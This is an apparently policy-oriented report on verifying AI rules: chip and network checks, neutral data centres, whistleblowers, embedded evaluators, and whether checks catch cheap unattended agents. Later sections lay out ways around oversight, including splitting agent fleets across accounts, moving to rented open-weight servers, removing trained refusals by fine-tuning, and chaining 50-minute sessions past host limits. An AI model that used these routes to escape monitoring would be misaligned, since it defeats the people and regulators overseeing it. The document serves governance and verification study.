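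An inspectorate could also check governments instead of companies. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this with civil aviation, where an international body judges whether states have put common standards into national law. They expect operators to prefer such indirect checks, which protect secrets, and verifiers to prefer direct ones, which provide more reliable information.

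### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They define a layer as a set of similar methods that could verify compliance without relying on the other layers.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what a chip has run | Some chips have early versions | The verifier may not trust the chip's suppliers |
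| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Encrypted traffic is unreadable without the key |
| Analog sensors | Power draw and similar measurements, compared with the declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved | Limited precision |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report | Could start with little preparation | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
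| Staff interviews | Inconsistent answers | Could start with little preparation | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacking | Already in use | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The chip features include secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues see reasons to expect that attackers could hack the current versions.

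Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New on-chip features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. The shorter estimate looks optimistic, because Baker and colleagues calculate that precise measurement may need a device for every chip, or millions of devices.

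The layers are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A few agents could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error, and the staff-based layers would be unreliable because too few people would know about the agents. Baker and colleagues think that chip features and network taps might still work at this scale, because they could give a verifier a full view of the code and data on the chips.

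### A data centre that both sides control

The Oxford report's main proposal is a neutral data centre that the two sides would build, guard and monitor together. A check would take four steps:

1. In the operator's own data centres, the chips or the network equipment produce hashes of the code, data and weights in use.
2. The operator later sends the underlying data to the neutral data centre, where a computer confirms that it matches the hashes.
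3. The verifier's tests run on the data. The operator can review the testing software beforehand, although some of the test content stays secret.
4. Both sides learn only whether the data complied with the rule.

This works much like the replay scheme described earlier, but also specifies who controls the replay computer. Nothing would enter or leave the building that houses it without both sides' consent. The building would ideally be in a country aligned with neither side, and each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the site. Inspectors would also have to examine the hardware in the operator's data centres, and both sides would then monitor it continuously.

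The tests examine the content of the work, so they could reveal a forbidden agent whose power draw looks like ordinary inference, but only if the hashed data included enough of the agent's calls to reconstruct a session.

Harack and colleagues classify rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think construction of a neutral data centre could start immediately, but acknowledge that it raises security problems with no publicly known robust solution. The five-year estimate is therefore more a research goal than a construction schedule.

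### Chip registries and site inspections

A chip registry lists AI chips and their owners. Each chip needs an identifier that is hard to fake, such as a secret key built into the hardware. If inspectors update the registry only during in-person visits, Harack and colleagues suggest that gluing glitter to each chip and photographing it may be enough, presumably because the random pattern is hard to copy. New chips are fairly easy to register because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced ones. Consumer graphics cards are much harder to track because there are so many.

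Inspectors can compare the registry with the AI chips in a building, but not often, because there are millions of chips. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend one full inspection of each data centre, followed by random checks and visits after repairs or when the verifier has a specific suspicion.

These methods could expose a hidden cluster, which would help verify a ban on large training runs, but they would reveal almost nothing about forbidden agent work that has no distinctive compute signal. For example, an inspector could count every chip in a data centre and find the inventory correct while one of those chips was running the bookshop's agent.

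### Whistleblowers and staff interviews

Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal forbidden agent work that looks like ordinary inference, as long as enough people know about it. For example, an engineer may know that a team leaves agents running overnight with approvals switched off, which no meter can detect.

Baker and colleagues counted the people that developers credited on well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 94% with 287 people (1 − 0.99²⁸⁷) and 5% with five. A determined operator would keep the group small and choose its members for loyalty. The groups may shrink anyway as AI takes over more of the engineering.

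A government might also watch its engineers and block their messages. Baker and colleagues propose requiring it to send relevant staff on regular visits to a building that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. Staff could read their employer's declarations on a supervised computer and tell the verifier if something didn't match what they knew. Rewards could also encourage whistleblowers, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission reports awarding them $600 million in 2023. To discourage false accusations, a verifier could pay only for reports that it had independently confirmed.

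Harack and colleagues are more sceptical of such methods when the stakes are high, because the operator can keep witnesses away from the interviewers. They would use staff evidence alongside other checks but wouldn't let an agreement depend on it.

Even in a private company, employees may be unsure what they can tell outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, interviews will be less informative if staff think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator.

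### What regulators can demand

A domestic regulator can compel a company to cooperate, which a private evaluator can't. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission demand documents and other information from a developer. The Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

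Annex XIII of the Act includes a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools among the criteria for deciding whether it poses systemic risk, but neither the annex nor the two articles forbid anyone to train or run an autonomous agent. The Commission could use these powers to find out how a developer had trained an agent, as part of judging the model's risks. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission cannot use it to check a government's own military agents.

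Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. These measures help settle who checks a company, but an auditor could look for forbidden agent work only if another rule defined what was forbidden.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators watch models during training, follow decisions about how the models are used and question staff. Evaluators could also check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

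Unlike a detector, such a team could ask whether a burst of sandboxes was for training or evaluation, then check the answer against the training records. If one had been at OpenAI during the September pause, it could have looked for signs that the halted work was continuing.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. METR could therefore examine how Anthropic trains and uses agents, but would have to rely on the company's account of much of what customers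 do with them.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three levels, and METR is at the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. It presents these agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

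Under embedded evaluation, companies promise evaluators access but don't agree to any limit on agent training or autonomy. An evaluator can check whether a company has kept a promise to pause a training run, but without such a promise there may be nothing to enforce. The companies also choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

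### Secrecy during inspection

Some of the information that helps a verifier judge an agent may also be useful to competitors building their own. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The measures discussed included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Under the terms announced a few days later, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted text.

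States have agreed to inspections of much more sensitive sites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile facilities. According to Harack and colleagues, all earlier agreements on nuclear weapons had relied on each side's own intelligence. Negotiators took a long time to settle what inspectors could examine, partly because some banned missiles closely resembled permitted ones. Inspection rules for nuclear weapons can also limit what inspectors learn, for example by requiring that an object stay covered while they weigh and measure it.

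Harack and colleagues argue that data centres should be easier to inspect, because visitors see little beyond the building's layout, equipment and cables. They advise states to keep military hardware elsewhere so that inspectors don't come across it. Arms-control inspections are a convincing precedent for counting chips, but less so for finding agents. Measuring a missile can help show whether a treaty bans it, but a physical inspection can't show whether a person approved an agent's last email. That evidence is in the logs, alongside customers' data and the developer's methods.

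If automated tests couldn't settle a case, Harack and colleagues would let a human assessor read selected material inside the neutral data centre and send out only a yes or no for each judgement. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code at tightly controlled sites. Because assessors would remember what they read, they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any state or leading AI company. In extreme cases, they might have to live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents could eventually do the reading, since their memory can be wiped, but say it is unclear when the agents will be reliable enough.

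## Whether any check catches a cheap agent built on a permitted model

Inspectors who visit data centres and evaluators who question a developer's staff are unlikely to find a lone programmer who builds an agent by writing a short loop around a permitted model. Such an agent involves no forbidden training, unapproved model or published framework. If it is also cheap and capable, enforcing a rule against autonomous agents depends on the few checks that can observe how people use a model.

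### The size and price of a minimal agent

*mini-swe-agent* is a complete scaffold for fixing software bugs. It has 100 lines of Python, plus about 100 more for the environment, the model and the script that starts it. It works like the loop in the invoice example, but the model's only tool is a command shell, which is enough for most work a person could do by typing commands.

The SWE-bench team uses this loop to compare models on coding tests because the loop gives the models so little help. The human-checked version of the tests contains 500 real problems reported on GitHub, and a solution counts if the repaired software passes its tests. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives results for 88 combinations of model and scaffold, 84 of which use the minimal loop. In the table below, the last column is the cost per task multiplied by the number of tasks one loop could attempt in 24 hours.

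| Model in the minimal loop | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Time per task | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | 9 min 37 s | $193 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | $0.10 | 4 min | $36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | $1.15 | 3 min 2 s | $546 |
| GLM 5.3 | 95.4% | $0.34 | 14 min 1 s | $35 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | $0.04 | 3 min 21 s | $17 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2% | $0.46 | 6 min 43 s | $99 |

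An agent that performs nearly as well as the best on the list costs about $35 a day to run. The scores probably overstate how capable all the models are, because the problems are public and some may have been in the training data. Vals AI has also stopped running the benchmark on new models because the best scores are so close to the maximum. But even if the true success rates are much lower, price won't stop anyone from running a single agent.

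Renting hardware costs more for a single loop. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, has 229 billion parameters, as Vats and Golev report in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026). At one byte each, the parameters take up 229 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs $576 a day, but it can run many loops at once. A smaller model might need only one chip, at $72 a day. One such model, Qwen 3.8 27B, has 27 billion parameters and solved 86% of the tasks in Vals AI's tests.

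### Elaborate scaffolds against simple ones

If capable agents needed elaborate scaffolds, a regulator could concentrate on the few companies that make them. In 2023 scaffolds did seem to matter a lot. Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra pre-training would match the gains from various improvements made without retraining. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues summarise that work and report that some techniques were worth 10 to 100 times as much training compute, and a scaffold called LATS about 10 times. With a tenfold gain, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would perform like one trained with 10²⁶, so a cap on training would be much less strict than it looked.

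Recent comparisons show smaller gains in coding. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether two commercial coding agents achieve longer time horizons than METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. One scaffold, ReAct, is a plain loop. The other, Triframe, has the model propose several actions and rate them before it carries out the best one.

The researcher repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each commercial agent came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage, since people normally use them interactively and METR's versions had some technical problems. METR also didn't test the version of GPT-5 made for Codex.

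Vals AI's results point the same way. It ran two models in the minimal loop and in commercial scaffolds:

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Minimal loop | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT 5.5 | Minimal loop | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
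| | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

With both models, the minimal loop solved more tasks than the commercial scaffolds. With 500 tasks, chance could explain the 2.8-point gap for Claude but probably not the 6.2-point gap for GPT 5.5. The commercial scaffolds were faster and cost less.

Vats and Golev also found that scaffolds affect token use more than success rates. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, the success rates of any two scaffolds differed by at most 8 percentage points, which is within or at the edge of what chance would produce with so few tasks. But the OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Some of that difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens.

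Other studies find much larger effects. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared scaffolds designed for a particular kind of task with a general one. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing published research and in 11 of 12 on fixing software. Gundlach and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data and found that a specialised scaffold could sometimes reach the same accuracy for a hundredth of the cost. After they accounted for price and type of task, scaffolds explained more of the differences in accuracy than models did.

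*Coding Agents Have Converged* examined public entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard. The 2026 paper reports that when the same model appeared with several scaffolds, the best and worst scores were typically 15.6 points apart. When the same scaffold appeared with several models, the typical range was 12 points. Repeat entries with the same model and scaffold also differed, typically by 5.4 points, so some of the 15.6 is noise or unrecorded changes. The paper goes on to separate the two effects with the formula

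score = average + scaffold effect + model effect

and finds that they are of similar size. But it fits 16 free parameters to only 20 results, so the close fit is weak evidence.

The two groups of studies may disagree partly because their methods differ. Leaderboard entries come from different teams and dates, and some use models as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the general scaffold they used as a baseline, and that the specialised scaffolds may be tuned to the tests. METR, Vals AI, and Vats and Golev ran newer models under more uniform conditions. Their results suggest that a simple loop is now enough to get most of a current model's coding ability, although a good scaffold may do the same work far more cheaply. Web browsing and other work could be different.

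### How much comes from training

Vals AI tested models in the same minimal loop. The weakest, Command A, solved 7.8% of the tasks, and the strongest solved 97%. OpenAI's models improved from 69% with GPT-5 to 96.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain that a better scaffold can't explain. These results fit poorly with Ansari's claim in *Beyond Training* that an agent's capability comes from its scaffold as much as from its model.

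How much of the improvement comes from training on agent tasks is less certain. Newer models also differ in size, pre-training data and other respects, and none of these comparisons separates the causes. A clean experiment would take two copies of one pre-trained model, train them identically except that only one is trained on agent tasks, and test both in several scaffolds. The effect of training may also depend on the scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues found exceptionally high performance on research tasks when Claude models ran in Claude Code. They speculate that Anthropic may train its models inside that scaffold, but acknowledge that their data can't show this.

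If agentic training is as important as it seems, a limit on it would also limit what people could later achieve with a scaffold. The limit would have to apply before a developer released the model, because nobody can remove the training from copies people have already downloaded. Clever scaffolds could still partly compensate, as they did in 2023. Like filtering the training data, the limit would make agents less capable without preventing simple ones such as the invoice agent.

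### Two agents against every check

Suppose a rule permits a model but forbids anyone to run it for more than an hour without a person's approval. A programmer puts the model in a 200-line loop that works on a company's software unattended for 24 hours. The loop calls either a hosted model or MiniMax M2.5 running on a single rented server. The table shows what each check would observe and whether it would flag the violation.

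| Check | Hosted model | Open-weight model on a rented server |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw and chip telemetry | Cannot: inference, mixed with other customers' work | Cannot: inference on eight chips |
| Signs of long-horizon reinforcement learning | Cannot: no weight updates | Cannot: no weight updates |
| Traffic limits, replay and memory wipes | Cannot: an approved model gave every answer | Cannot: the same, if the server has these checks at all |
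| Hosting and API logs | Might: text and time of every request, but no reliable record of approvals | Cannot: chip-hours and network use, but no text |
| Controls on agent frameworks | Cannot: the programmer wrote the loop | Cannot: the programmer wrote the loop |
| Web traffic | Might: page visits, if the agent uses a browser | Might: page visits, if the agent uses a browser |
| Payments and accounts | Cannot: an ordinary bill for API use | Cannot: an ordinary bill for a server |
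| Reports from affected services | Might: unusual activity, if the agent harms someone who notices | Might: unusual activity, if the agent harms someone who notices |
| Refusal trained into the model | Might: a clue in the text that nobody is present | Might: the same clue, until the programmer removes the refusal by fine-tuning |
| Chip registry and site inspections | Cannot: all the chips are where they should be | Cannot: all the chips are where they should be |
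| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Cannot: nobody else knows | Cannot: nobody else knows |

No check is guaranteed to flag either agent. Most of the checks marked "cannot" return a correct result, because the chips are running inference on an approved model. Making those checks more accurate would not help.

The API log is the most likely way to catch the hosted agent. At Claude Opus 5's pace in the Vals AI tests, one loop would process about 163 million tokens a day, counting text resent with each call. It would also run all night without pausing. A provider could notice both without reading any text. But a business that serves customers in several time zones through one account might produce the same pattern, so the provider would have grounds to ask questions but not to close the account.

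Some invented detection rates show how far apart the two cases are. Say the log check catches half of such agents, websites catch 5%, affected services catch 0.5%, and refusal stops a third. If these checks fail independently, together they catch about 68% of the hosted agents:

1 − (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.995 × 0.67) = 0.68

The log check does not apply to the rented server. If the programmer has also removed the refusal, the total falls to about 5%. An agent on the programmer's own computer would be even harder to find, because no hosting company would have the programmer's name and billing record. Ansari concludes that no shared system monitors such use, which leaves control of the chips as the fallback.

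### Permitting only models that stay weak

A regulator could respond by permitting only models that perform poorly even in the best known scaffold. An evaluator would run each model in several scaffolds, take the best result and add a safety margin for scaffolds not yet invented. Gundlach and colleagues recommend this procedure, without the margin, for measuring the most a system can do.

Testing a model in one scaffold would not be enough, especially outside coding. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. The score was 0.85 for reproducing research and 0.15 for web browsing, though the web browsing estimate is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.58). METR's preliminary results show the same problem on a small scale, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

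Testing several scaffolds is affordable. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The results are harder to interpret, because a faulty scaffold can make a model seem weak. On three of their benchmarks, about 40% of failed tasks involved at least one obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. More computing doesn't reliably reveal a model's full ability either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting didn't improve accuracy.

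A bigger problem is deciding what counts as weak. OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B ranks second from last on the Vals AI list, yet in the minimal loop it solved a third of the tasks, including 14% of those that would take a person one to four hours. A limit strict enough to exclude it would exclude almost every model on the list, along with the chatbots and supervised coding assistants that people build on them. A looser limit would allow agents that can do a fair amount of unsupervised work.

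The permitted list would also need regular revision. If the evaluator found that a new scaffold made a hosted model too capable, the provider could withdraw the model, but it would be too late to withdraw an open-weight one. A fixed cap on training compute would be a poor substitute for testing. Ansari estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, so after two years the same cap would allow a model that once needed about nine times as much compute.

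This approach is therefore most useful for new open-weight models near the frontier, whose developers can still decide not to publish them. It can delay private access to the most capable agents, but it can't prevent simple ones.

### Limiting unattended sessions at the host

A provider could instead stop serving a session after an hour unless a person confirms that they are present. Since a scaffold can send a typed message automatically, a code sent to the customer's phone would be better evidence. Someone who wanted to run an agent overnight would then have to stay awake to enter the codes or connect the phone to the scaffold. Connecting the phone would defeat the check, but it would be good evidence of intent to evade it.

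A current agent can do a lot in an hour, however. Vals AI groups the 500 tasks by how long they would take a person, and the midpoints of those ranges give an average of about 37 minutes. In one hour, Claude Opus 5 could attempt six such tasks in the minimal loop, or roughly 4 hours of human work, and GPT-5.6 Sol could attempt 19, or roughly 12 hours. The programmer could also end each session after 50 minutes and have the scaffold start another with the agent's notes, so the provider would have to apply the limit to the account rather than the session.

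Companies that use one account to serve thousands of people would need an exemption from the limit, and the provider would have to trust them to apply it to their own customers. Legitimate overnight work would also need an exemption. These burdens seem acceptable if the rule covers only the most capable hosted models, but not if it covers every model that can run a loop.

Strict limits at hosts would also give people a reason to move to open-weight models. Under the earlier assumptions, the programmer would pay $576 a day for a server instead of $36 for API calls, and would get a weaker model. That would deter casual users. But someone who wanted 50 agents would pay about $12 a day for each, if one server could handle that many.

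### Watching for fleets

The remaining option is to accept that small violations will go unpunished and look for large fleets of agents. A thousand loops running Claude Opus 5 all day would cost about $193,000 and process 163 billion tokens. A provider would almost certainly notice that much use on one account. If the operator split the fleet across 1,000 accounts, each would look like a single heavy user, and the provider would have to connect them through payment details, shared instructions or identical timing.

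Token counts are an unreliable measure of a fleet's size. Given the 40-fold difference that Vats and Golev found, 1,000 agents in an efficient scaffold could use fewer tokens than 50 in a wasteful one. A provider would get a better estimate by counting concurrent sessions, though it would first have to group API calls into sessions.

A fleet of open-weight agents can run on little hardware. If one server can run 50 loops, 1,000 agents need 20 servers with 160 chips, which would cost about $11,500 a day at $3 per chip-hour. Baker and colleagues had in mind a far larger scale, thousands of chips for months, and the operator could rent the 20 servers from several companies. Ansari warns that many small deployments could together use as much computing as one large one without any of them being big enough to detect. Cloud companies could partly address this by pooling their records of large customers,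 as banks do, but 20 servers is an ordinary order for a software business.

### Whether dangerous work needs detectable scale

Leaving small agents alone makes sense if they can't do much harm. Supporters can point out that the most capable models are hosted, so their providers can monitor them, and that a serious operation needs many agents for a long time. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved about 700 agents. At the daily costs above, running 700 agents for three days would cost $76,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $405,000 with Claude Opus 5. These estimates are rough because the daily costs come from coding tests and the agents in the attack did different work. Still, a provider would have good reason to examine a new customer who spent that much in three days.

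The argument is strongest for AI research. Agents that try to build a better model have to train models and test their ideas, which takes many chips. Even if nobody can detect the agents, a verifier may be able to detect their experiments through checks on power draw, chip registries and approved models.

Hacking and fraud are different, because their targets supply most of what an attacker needs. The Medicare breach involved one agent doing ordinary research, with no unusual use of computing. It shows that an agent can enter a government system without any sign of large-scale activity, though it did limited damage as far as anyone knows and doesn't prove that a single agent could cause a catastrophe. The number of agents in the Hugging Face attack can't be treated as a minimum, since nobody knows how few would have been enough.

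Open-weight models weaken the claim that dangerous capability stays with a few hosts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a four-month lag means open models can handle tasks a little less than half as long. On the Vals AI list, the open-weight GLM 5.3 is less than two points behind the leader, and both solved 90% of the tasks that would take a person one to four hours. The true gap is probably wider, because a test can't separate the best models well when they solve almost all of it.

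An average lag is also a poor guide to the lag in any particular skill, and the strongest open models may be too large for one server. But if the estimate is roughly right, limits at hosts delay access to a given level of capability by months, not years, unless developers of open-weight models accept limits too. Verifiers will also need to find smaller fleets as each agent becomes more capable. A threshold of 1,000 agents that seems safe with today's models might be too high for next year's.
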